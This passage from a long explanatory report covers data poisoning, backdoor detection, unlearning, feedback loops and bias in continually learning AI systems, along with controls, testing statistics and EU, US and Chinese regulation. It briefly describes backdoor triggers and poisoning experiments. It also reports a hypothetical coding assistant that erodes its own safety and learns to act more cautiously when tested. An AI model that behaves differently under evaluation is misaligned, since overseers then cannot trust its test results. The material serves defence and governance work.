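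Other methods search for the trigger. For an image classifier, software can gradually adjust a small patch until it makes many different pictures receive the same label. If a very small patch is enough, the model may have a backdoor. Text is harder to search because it consists of separate tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences, which would take about four years to test at a million per second. Access to the weights can narrow the search, but a trigger may also be a writing style or a combination of conditions. Li and colleagues note that defences applied after training generally need the weights and a small set of clean data, which someone who only rents access to a commercial model may not have.

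### From a bad answer to its source

Once someone has noticed a bad answer, the developer can try to trace it. Influence functions estimate how each training example affected a given output without retraining the model for every example. For a training example $z$ and a bad answer $b$, the estimate is proportional to

$$\nabla L(b)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

where $\nabla L$ shows how the loss changes as the weights change, and $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. A large positive value means that learning from $z$ also made the bad answer more likely. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses this idea to find poison from as little as one affected test case. After retraining without the examples it identified, the researchers had removed several kinds of poisoning on different datasets, and the method did better than five other ways of finding the poison.

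Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers also study unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights to remove the effect of chosen examples. Unlearning is unreliable even when the developer has found all the poisoned examples. *MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods under that assumption, and the results varied considerably with the type of attack. One method preserved the model's accuracy when removing 2,500 wrongly labelled images but not when removing 5,000.

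Developers may not find all of the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that even full retraining then fails as a standard of comparison, because the new model still learns from the poison that nobody found. If a developer finds 250 of 500 poisoned documents and retrains without them, the other 250 could be enough to recreate the gibberish backdoor. To remove the backdoor, an unlearning method would have to generalise from the known examples to the hidden ones. *Potion* (2024) made some progress on this, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% with an earlier method to 1.41%. But *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods get rapidly worse when the developer has identified less than 80% of the corrupted data, and fail against large-scale poisoning.

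A self-learning system can also be restored to a version from before the poison arrived. Suppose poison entered a spam filter's data in week 30 and the company notices in week 40. It can restore the version from week 29 and repeat the later updates without the suspect mail. This requires a reliable date and a saved copy of the model, but not a list of every poisoned message. But if the company cannot separate good mail from bad, it also loses up to ten weeks of genuine learning. A gradual feedback loop or a bias that was present from the start may leave no clean version to restore.

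### Do attackers or defenders have the advantage?

Banerjee and Aarne stress that as datasets grow, a small number of poisoned documents becomes harder to find by sampling or reading. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, someone who reads 10,000 at random has only about a 2.5% chance of seeing one. They add that training turns the poison into a pattern in the model's weights, where there is no suspicious line of code for security software to flag.

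The opposite argument is that defenders have the advantage because they inspect last. An attacker has to publish the poison before knowing which filters a developer will use. The developer can keep the filters secret, apply new ones to old data and test the model before release. The defence can also succeed without finding every poisoned example, as it did in the image experiment where 57 remained.

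Inspecting last gives the developer an advantage against conspicuous triggers and repeated text, but it was not enough against the attack in *Phantom Transfer*, even when the filters had a description of that attack. The advantage is also smaller in a self-learning system, where an attacker can watch how each new version behaves and adjust the poison for the next update. The developer still inspects last in each round, but a schedule as fast as Cursor's leaves little time for an audit or a search for backdoors.

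## What should an organisation do to keep its training data sound?

Filtering and robust training protect an update at one stage. An organisation can also act earlier, when the data arrive, and later, when it tests and releases the new version. For example, the company that retrains its spam filter every week has a batch of 10,000 messages this week. Some labels come from staff who pressed the spam button and the rest from the filter itself. The table shows the batch's progress from arrival to release.

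| Control | Helps against | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Record the source of each message and label | All three kinds of corruption, by making them traceable | False data from a trusted source |
| Document whom the dataset covers and how people labelled it | Bias | Poisoning, and feedback loops that start later |
| Hash and sign the batch | Poisoning by someone who alters stored data | Anything already wrong on arrival |
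| Limit who can add data, and how much | Poisoning | Bias, feedback loops, attackers with many accounts |
| Hold the batch in quarantine | Poisoning that someone soon notices | Bias, feedback loops, subtle poison |
| Test on a protected set that people labelled | Bias, feedback loops, general damage from poison | Backdoors, and biases the labellers share |
| Release in stages | Sudden failures from any cause | Slow feedback loops, backdoors, long-standing bias |
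| Monitor the released version | Feedback loops, general damage, new gaps between groups | Rare or targeted errors |
| Roll back | Poison or a feedback loop with a known starting date | Bias that was there from the start |

### Recording where the data came from

For each message, the company should store the time it arrived, who or what chose its label, and which version of the filter was running. An engineer can then leave out the 20 genuine invoices that the filter labelled as spam. If an account turns out to belong to a spammer, the engineer can also find everything it contributed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each piece of synthetic data. They also recommend logging every filter and transformation, because a cleaning step can do damage too, as Cursor's engineers found when they discarded invalid tool calls.

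Documentation describes the dataset as a whole. If it had recorded that all the legitimate mail came from volunteers in the engineering department, the company would have known that the accounts department's invoices were missing. *TEDI* (2025), a set of indicators for judging such documentation, also covers dataset versions, a process for removing records, and independent audits.

### Protecting the batch

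The company can calculate a hash of the batch when it arrives and check that the batch still matches the hash just before training. But an attacker who can change both the batch and the stored hash would go unnoticed. A digital signature prevents this, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend that anyone who revises a dataset sign the revision, and that organisations keep the history in a ledger that allows additions but no alterations. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, they advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database. These measures don't help if the spammers' false labels were already in the batch when the company signed it, because the signature would still be valid.

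Access rules limit who can change the data after it arrives. Banerjee and Aarne suggest requiring more than one person to approve any change to a dataset, which makes sabotage by a single employee harder. Outsiders who contribute through the spam button need a different limit, such as a cap on reports per account. If the company accepts two "not spam" reports per account each week, an attacker with five accounts can get only ten of the 60 "lottery" messages in the earlier example accepted, and the word's score falls to 0.77 instead of 0.41.

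Attackers can try to get around limits on submissions by opening more accounts or varying what they submit. NIST (2025) describes an incident involving VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files. Someone submitted samples of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which caused that family to be misclassified. The samples were similar but not identical, so a limit on identical files would not have stopped the attack.

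For data from the web, the agencies suggest trusting a pairing of image and caption only if it appears on many different sites. This makes poisoning harder, but it also excludes true information that only one site has published. The check can also fail when sites copy each other. The invented story about President Trump's death looked better supported after a second website repeated it.

Quarantining data gives people time to notice a problem, which is why Carlini and colleagues suggested holding back each copy of Wikipedia. The company could hold its batch for a few days while staff correct wrong labels. The delay will help with the invoices in the spam folder only if someone checks the folder.

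### A test that can detect harm to one group

Before release, the company needs a test set that the filter has not influenced. It can take a random sample of all incoming mail, including messages the filter would block, and have people label it. These messages must never enter the training data. The labels must also measure the right outcome. A hospital that tested its health algorithm against future costs, rather than patients' health needs, would have found no problem, however carefully it protected the test set.

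Suppose the current filter wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate messages from people writing in a second language, and the company wants to notice if a new version blocks 7%. It accepts a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed (95% confidence) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size (80% power). The number of legitimate messages from this group that it needs for each version is about

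$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1 = 0.05$ and $p_2 = 0.07$ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for this confidence and power. The result is roughly 2,200. An overall test would be a poor substitute. If the group sends 4% of legitimate mail, a rise of two points in its error rate adds only 0.08 points to the total.

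The formula assumes separate samples for the two versions. Testing both on the same messages usually requires fewer messages, because only those they disagree on affect the comparison. If 3% of the messages are wrongly blocked only by the new version and 1% only by the old one, about 780 messages are enough.

A test set also wears out. Developers who learn whether each version passed can adjust the next one until it passes, perhaps without any real improvement. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculated how much larger a test set must be to allow for this. After $H$ tests there are $2^H$ possible sequences of passes and failures, and the estimate has to be reliable for all of them. For one accuracy figure, this requires

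$$n = \frac{\ln(2^H) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

labelled examples, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error in the estimate and $\delta$ the accepted chance of exceeding it. With 32 tests and $\delta = 0.0001$, the company needs about 6,300 examples for a tolerance of five percentage points and 157,000 for one point. If the results go to a separate team and the developers do not see them, 63,000 are enough for the stricter tolerance. Renggli and colleagues found ways to reduce these numbers by up to a factor of 100 for some common tests. Once a set has served its planned number of tests, the developers can have it for their own experiments and the testers need a new one.

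### Why every update needs a fixed baseline

Suppose each weekly update raises the group's error rate by 0.2 points. With 2,200 messages per version, a comparison with the previous week's filter would raise an alarm about 6% of the time, hardly more than the 5% expected when nothing has changed. Reliably detecting such a small change would take about 190,000 messages per version. The updates therefore keep passing, and after 50 of them the error rate has risen from 5% to 15%.

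The company can avoid this by also comparing every candidate with one fixed version, such as the first one it tested thoroughly. After ten updates the gap is two points, which the test has an 80% chance of detecting. The company should run the old version on both recent mail and the original test set. If both versions do worse on recent mail, the mail has probably become harder to classify. If only the new one does worse, the updates are the more likely cause.

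Medical statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. It can occur when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for diagnostic software. A new version could pass if it was better on either sensitivity or specificity and at most five points worse on the other. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. The table shows sensitivity at the end of two simulations.

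| A new version has to pass a comparison with | Proposed versions get steadily worse | Proposed versions improve, then alternately worsen and improve |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |

In the first simulation, comparing each new version only with the previous one led to a loss of about seven points. Comparing with a fixed baseline prevented most of that loss but worked badly in the second simulation, because software that had improved a lot could lose most of its gains and still beat the original. The company should therefore compare each new version with the fixed baseline, the previous version and the best version so far.

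Strict approval also delays good updates. In another simulation, where every proposed update was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% when each version had to pass a comparison with all its predecessors and 79.0% when every update was approved. The strict policy failed when the ranking of the versions kept changing over time, ending with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for software that never changed. Feng and colleagues suggest combining automatic approval with thorough review by human experts every couple of years.

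### Release, monitoring and rollback

A new version of the filter that passes its tests can go to 5% of mailboxes first, or run alongside the old filter without acting on any mail so that engineers can compare the two. This limits the harm from a sudden failure. A feedback loop may take longer to appear, because the new version's decisions have to return as training data first. The trial also needs a measure of quality that differs from the training signal. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o largely lacked such a measure.

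After full release, the company can track how much mail the filter blocks, how often staff move messages out of the spam folder, and how both figures differ between departments. It should also have someone check a random sample of blocked messages each week, since staff rarely look at them. According to NIST, such monitoring usually reveals poisoning that damages a model's overall performance, but targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against.

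The agencies suggest, as a rule of thumb, that gradual change is more likely to be drift in the incoming data and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but orders for flowers jump before Valentine's Day without any attack, and a patient attacker can poison the data a little at a time. Feedback loops can also be gradual, and retraining on the latest data, the usual remedy for drift, may then make the problem worse.

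To roll back, the company needs saved copies of the model, its training data and its test results, and someone with the authority to act. It should decide in advance what would trigger a rollback, because otherwise a good result on another measure may persuade people to wait. Even after the old model is restored, the mail collected while the bad version was running may contain that version's mistakes, so engineers should suspend training, find those records and correct or remove them. They also need to correct past decisions, for example by releasing wrongly blocked mail and telling the people affected.

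### When safety evaluations go out of date

These tests assume that the model stays the same after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that this assumption fails for safety evaluations when a model keeps learning in use. Evaluators report on the model's abilities and risks, but after enough changes the report no longer describes it accurately.

A self-learning system can become less safe without any attacker. In the Initiative's imagined example, a coding assistant learns about software vulnerabilities from security researchers who have good reasons to discuss them. It also learns that people who object to a refusal are usually legitimate, and gradually refuses less. The same weights hold its safety training and its other knowledge, so new learning can overwrite both. It might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them.

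Continuous testing would help, but the model could then learn from the tests themselves. The Initiative proposes limiting how far a model may move from the version that evaluators tested, and automatically re-evaluating it if it passes that limit. It also suggests logging what the model has learned and keeping safety behaviour and new learning in separate components. These ideas are undeveloped. How far a model has moved is especially hard to define, because a small change in the weights might matter a great deal in one rare situation.

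When a model is updated in batches, an evaluation stays valid until the next version, which comes after about five hours on Cursor's fastest schedule. A company can use a hash to confirm that it is running the version it tested. Banerjee and Aarne point out that this check is much harder during training, because the constantly changing weights leave no stable version to compare against.

The Initiative argues only about changes in weights, but changes to an agent's memory can make an evaluation out of date just as quickly. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested refused far fewer harmful requests once it had stored its own strategies in memory. An evaluation of an agent should therefore cover a saved copy of its memory, tools and instructions along with the model.

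### What the official guidance covers

The agencies' guidance of May 2025 is for organisations that use AI in their daily work. It lists ten practices:

1. Use reliable sources and track provenance.
2. Check that data have not changed in storage or transit.
3. Sign datasets and revisions.
4. Process data on trusted computing systems.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and control access.
6. Encrypt data.
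7. Store data securely.
8. Use methods that protect privacy.
9. Delete data securely.
10. Keep reassessing the risks.

Most of these measures apply ordinary computer security to training data. The agencies add that an organisation has to verify its system each time it introduces new data or user feedback. The spam filter would therefore need to be verified 52 times a year.

The guidance is strongest on tampering and poisoning. It also recommends auditing regularly for bias, using representative data and collecting biased outputs to learn from. It contains little advice on feedback loops. Its examples of drift are external changes, such as a switch from miles to kilometres, rather than changes the system itself causes. To counter poisoning, the agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data, but this did not prevent the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' later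 experiment.

NIST's report on attacks is more useful for judging a defence than for organising a company's work. It classifies attacks by the attacker's aims and abilities, and explains where the known defences fail. Its advice for language models includes treating the model as an untrusted part of the system, so that a corrupted output can do only limited harm. For example, an email assistant can be prevented from sending messages without approval.

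The ISO/IEC 5259 standards focus on data quality, so they are better suited to preventing unrepresentative samples and careless labels than to dealing with a hidden backdoor. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) explains how the series fits together. Part 2 covers measuring and reporting quality, Part 3 sets requirements for managing it, Part 4 gives processes for tasks such as labelling, and Part 5 covers oversight by an organisation's leadership.

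Organisations can seek certification under Part 3 of ISO/IEC 5259, for example through SGS's *ISO/IEC 5259-3 Certification*. But Part 3 leaves the detailed methods and measurements to each organisation, so a certificate is stronger evidence that a company manages data quality systematically than that any particular dataset is sound.

NIST is working on more specific advice. In January 2026 it circulated an outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), which proposes security controls for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive models. In July it published draft templates for documenting datasets and models. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026), NIST plans to submit the final draft to a standards body as a proposal for a voluntary standard.

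### Do organisations follow these practices?

Audits of public datasets have found large gaps in their records. *VIDS* (2026) checked four well-known collections of medical images and scored them an average of 8% for provenance and 25% for documentation of quality. Three of the four had no record of where individual annotations came from. The fourth, LIDC-IDRI, described its annotation procedure in a publication but did not record the tool or date for each annotation in machine-readable form. Low scores were to be expected, because *VIDS* measured the datasets against a standard that it proposes itself, and no earlier standard had required such records.

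*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) looked at datasets on several public repositories. About 92% had descriptions of their contents and 95% had descriptions of earlier uses, but only a couple listed uses to avoid, and none included an analysis of how the dataset might affect the people in it. The audit also found no information about how the owners managed older versions. This is a serious omission for a self-learning system, because a developer who cannot obtain last year's data cannot easily repeat last year's training. Companies may keep better records of their private data, but these audits provide no evidence either way.

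Renggli and colleagues report that even experienced engineers at large technology companies could be "clueless" about how to build a test set for a given level of reliability.

Evidence that these practices work comes from separate experiments and incidents. Feng and colleagues' simulations support using a fixed baseline. Source records allowed Motwani to clear poisoned notes from agents' memories, and OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o worked. None of this shows how much corruption an organisation would avoid by adopting all the practices together. Measuring that would require comparing similar organisations with and without them.

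### Speed, privacy and cost

A week in quarantine is a long time for a spam filter's training data, because a spam campaign can change within hours. While the batch goes through the full process, the company can block the new campaign with a temporary rule that expires after a few days. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* makes a similar distinction for AI products. Changes to memories and instructions are fairly easy to inspect and reverse, especially when a person approves them, while routine changes to weights require much more trust. But even a reversible change needs testing if it can affect many people before anyone notices.

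Checking for bias often requires information that privacy rules are meant to keep out of a dataset. If 4% of legitimate mail comes from second-language writers, the company needs about 55,000 randomly chosen legitimate messages to get 2,200 from this group. If it knows who these writers are, it can sample their mail directly. A lender or hospital might have to ask people about race or disability. It could keep the answers in a separate file that only the testers can open, but people may still reasonably refuse to answer.

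Provenance records can also reveal who did the labelling. LIDC-IDRI conceals the identities of the people who read its scans, which protects them but makes it harder to trace one reader's errors. The agencies acknowledge that an organisation may also have to delete old material from a ledger that is normally only added to. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a model, can both protect people and reduce the influence of poisoned data, but NIST warns that it may lower accuracy.

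How long testing takes depends mainly on the labelling. At ten seconds each, a person can label 2,200 emails in about six hours. At five minutes each, a specialist needs about 183 hours to label the same number of medical scans. Every additional group tested also needs its own labelled cases. Banerjee and Aarne note that many security measures slow developers down enough to discourage companies from adopting them.

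Small organisations can avoid some of this work by using another company's model. The agencies recommend asking the supplier to certify that its training data contained no *known* compromised data, though a supplier could truthfully certify this without having checked. They also advise organisations that cannot check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now, which would rule out most attempts to pretrain a language model on a small budget. The company with the spam filter can afford saved copies, limits on reports and a fixed test set. It could also update monthly instead of weekly, which would cut release tests from 52 to 12 a year but let more new spam reach staff.

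## What do laws and regulators require?

The company with the spam filter can choose its own testing schedule because the EU's AI Act doesn't class email filtering as high-risk. Developers of software that scores loan applicants or ranks job candidates will have less freedom, because the high-risk class covers sensitive uses listed in an annex, such as hiring, education and credit scoring. It also covers AI in products that already need outside safety approval, including many medical devices. One gap in the annex is that it covers software that predicts whether a particular person will commit a crime but doesn't mention software that only predicts where crime will happen, like PredPol.

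Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the official text, technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
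| AI Act duties on data, feedback loops and poisoning, for listed uses | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| The same duties, for AI in regulated products | Postponed to August 2, 2028 |
| EU permission to use sensitive data to check for bias | In force |
| EU disclosure of training data for general-purpose models | In force, but older models have until August 2, 2027 |
| US system for approving changes to medical devices in advance | In force; optional for manufacturers, binding once they use it |
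| Discrimination and privacy law | In force |
| China's rules on generative AI | In force |
| ISO/IEC standards and guidance from NIST and the security agencies | Voluntary |

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The amendment does not settle whether learning counts as a design change. If learning doesn't count, a hiring system released in November 2027 could retrain every week for years and remain exempt.

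### What Article 10 requires of training data

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, sets out the duties in Article 10. Developers of high-risk systems must manage how they collect, label and clean their data, track its origin, and state their assumptions about what it measures. Under this rule, the developer of the American health algorithm would have had to state that it was using cost as a measure of medical need, which might have exposed the problem.

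Developers must look for biases that could harm people's health, violate their rights or lead to illegal discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". They must take steps to correct these biases and must also identify gaps in the data. For a credit model, one gap is the missing repayment records of rejected applicants.

Checking for bias may require information about race, health or religion, which EU privacy law specially protects. The new Article 4a lets developers of high-risk systems use this information when strictly necessary, but only if no other data would do and they restrict access to it and delete it afterwards. It gives the same permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI, but does not oblige them to check. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's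 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so developers of high-risk systems could start checking about 16 months before they have to.

### Feedback loops and poisoning in Article 15

For high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also address any feedback loops that remain. This wording fits a credit model whose rejections keep certain applicants out of its data, but it fits CHARTwatch less well because correct alerts that lead to successful treatment contaminate its data. It is also unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if its developer retrains it once a year and releases a new version. Article 10 would still apply to that model.

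The Act requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data (data poisoning) or on pretrained components. It does not prescribe a method or a level of protection. Its general security rule concerns "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities. Lawyers could dispute whether this rule covers spammers who report junk as "not spam", because they use their own accounts and an ordinary button.

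A developer may also be able to show compliance through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. If a high-risk system falls under that law and meets certain conditions, it counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, which developers must store for a suitable period of at least six months. Six months of logs could help trace a sudden attack but would not cover a feedback loop like the one in the intensive-care simulations, where models deteriorated over yearly updates. For most listed uses, including hiring and credit, developers assess their own compliance without an outside body.

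### When does an update create a new system?

A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before release and again after any substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank, explains that a change is substantial if the developer did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes an exception for changes to a self-learning system if the developer specified and assessed them in advance.

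One of CERRE's examples is an employer that regularly retrains a hiring tool on the past twelve months of applications. The tool's performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends largely on what the first assessment covered, so developers have a reason to describe the expected changes broadly. If the employer makes a substantial modification itself, it takes on the developer's legal duties.

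In another example, a hospital uses one system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and a second system that uses this estimate to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but also changes what its scores mean. The alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system, and the update may not count as substantial on its own.

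Small updates can also add up, as with the spam filter whose error rate for one group rose from 5% to 15% over 50 updates. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of small changes amounts to a substantial one, but notes that this would increase developers' costs. The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification (European Commission, *Article 96*), but CERRE reported in June 2026 that they were still being prepared.

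### Approving changes in advance: the American approach

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed system for planned changes. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another application. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

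1. A description of the modifications, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner. It also states whether updates will be automatic and whether every user will receive the same version.
2. A modification protocol, which explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, and what results the version must achieve.
3. An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

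An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software gives live instructions to medical staff as they take ultrasound images of the heart. In a study by Narang and colleagues (2021), eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients. Cardiologists judged the images good enough to assess the size of the heart's main pumping chamber in 98.8% of cases.

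The FDA noted in its 2021 action plan for AI devices that the manufacturer had used a predetermined change control plan. The agency's rule for this type of device requires a protocol that states how large a change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and that gives the measures and pass marks for testing changes within its scope. An update that gives better instructions could therefore go ahead once it passes the agreed tests, but a version that also diagnosed heart disease would have a new purpose and need a new application.

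Such a plan depends on the quality of its tests. If treatment has contaminated the outcome records, as with CHARTwatch, a better version may look worse. If the protocol compares each version only with the last one, it allows the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated.

### What developers of general-purpose models must disclose

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission confirmed before the 2026 amendment that these rules already applied. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. It covers:

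- the main public and licensed datasets
- the largest sources of web data, generally the top 10% of domain names by amount of content
- whether the developer trained on data from users
- whether it trained on synthetic data, and which models produced it

The Act also requires more detailed technical documentation, including how the developer selected its data and checked it for unsuitable sources and bias. Regulators can request this documentation, but the public cannot. Developers of some open-source models don't have to produce it, but they must still publish the summary.

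The summary could help researchers trace synthetic data from one model to another, which matters for model collapse. It is much less useful against poisoning, because a list of the largest websites won't reveal a few hundred bad pages on small ones. Developers that keep training a model generally have to update the summary every six months, or sooner after a major change, but a model updated every five hours could go through more than 800 versions in six months.

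### Discrimination and privacy law

Discrimination law covers the results of a decision, whatever caused them. Under EU law, a neutral-looking rule can be illegal if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. US employment law has a similar doctrine, called disparate impact. As a rule of thumb, federal guidelines from 1978 treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. An update that looks routine can create a legal risk under this test. For example, if a hiring system selects 50% of one group and 42% of another, the ratio is 84%. If retraining lowers the second figure to 38%, the ratio falls to 76%, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

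In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but the order could not repeal the statutes, and private lawsuits remain possible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software screens candidates for many employers. A federal judge let parts of the case proceed in 2024, and in 2025 allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

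The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. It also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. These rules apply to every version of a system, but somebody usually has to notice the harm before they are enforced, and a rejected applicant rarely sees how the system treats others. Under the amended AI Act, bodies that enforce discrimination law can request a developer's compliance documents through the authority that supervises the market.

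### China's rules on training data

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Developers must obtain training data lawfully and take steps to make it more accurate, objective and diverse. They must also prevent discrimination when they select data. If they label data, they must write clear rules, train the labellers and check samples of their work. If a service produces illegal content, the provider must remove it and correct the model, for example through further training.

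A technical document from 2024 recommends that people inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen training items and that at least 96% pass. This makes the general duties much easier to check, although the document is not a law. A sample of 4,000 can detect common problems but would almost certainly miss a few hundred poisoned documents among 100 million.

### Can one approval cover a system that changes every day?

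Repeating a full assessment every day would be impractical, so approval has to cover the method of updating, as it does under the American plans and the EU's exception. Approving a single version gives much weaker protection. New York City, for example, requires an independent bias audit of certain hiring tools within the year before an employer uses them. A tool that changes daily could have changed hundreds of times since its audit.

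In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) also raises the question of who is responsible when a model changes through use. He imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination. Another company adapts the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate through everyday use. The agent caused the change but may be the least able to detect it. Regulators could continuously monitor each user's version, but Wilf-Townsend warns that this could threaten privacy.

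### Can anyone check that data are "free of errors"?

The Commission's 2021 proposal required training data to be free of errors and complete, which is impossible for most large datasets. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible" and in light of the system's purpose. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people concerned.

An inspector can check part of this. If the inspector compares 2,000 randomly chosen loan records with bank statements and finds 40 mistakes, the error rate is about 2%, plus or minus 0.6 points. But the Act does not specify an acceptable rate, so the inspector would have to judge whether the developer could reasonably have done better. The comparison also can't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and it would probably miss poisoned records if they were rare.

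Because the rule refers to the system's purpose, regulators have grounds to reject accurate records that measure the wrong thing, such as cost in place of medical need. The Act also requires developers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds set in advance. Developers choose the thresholds themselves, but a regulator can check whether a system met them.

### What industry and civil society want

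In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause on major parts of the Act. That November, 127 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's wider plans to loosen digital rules, which they saw as a threat to fundamental rights.

CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rules on substantial modification, arguing that companies may otherwise avoid improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. Its series of papers received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The concern is reasonable because an update is often the quickest way to correct an error. But the exemption could also cover a series of updates that slowly makes a system less fair, so the periodic check CERRE proposes is important. Until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, job applicants in the EU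 who are rejected by such a system will have to rely mainly on discrimination and privacy law.
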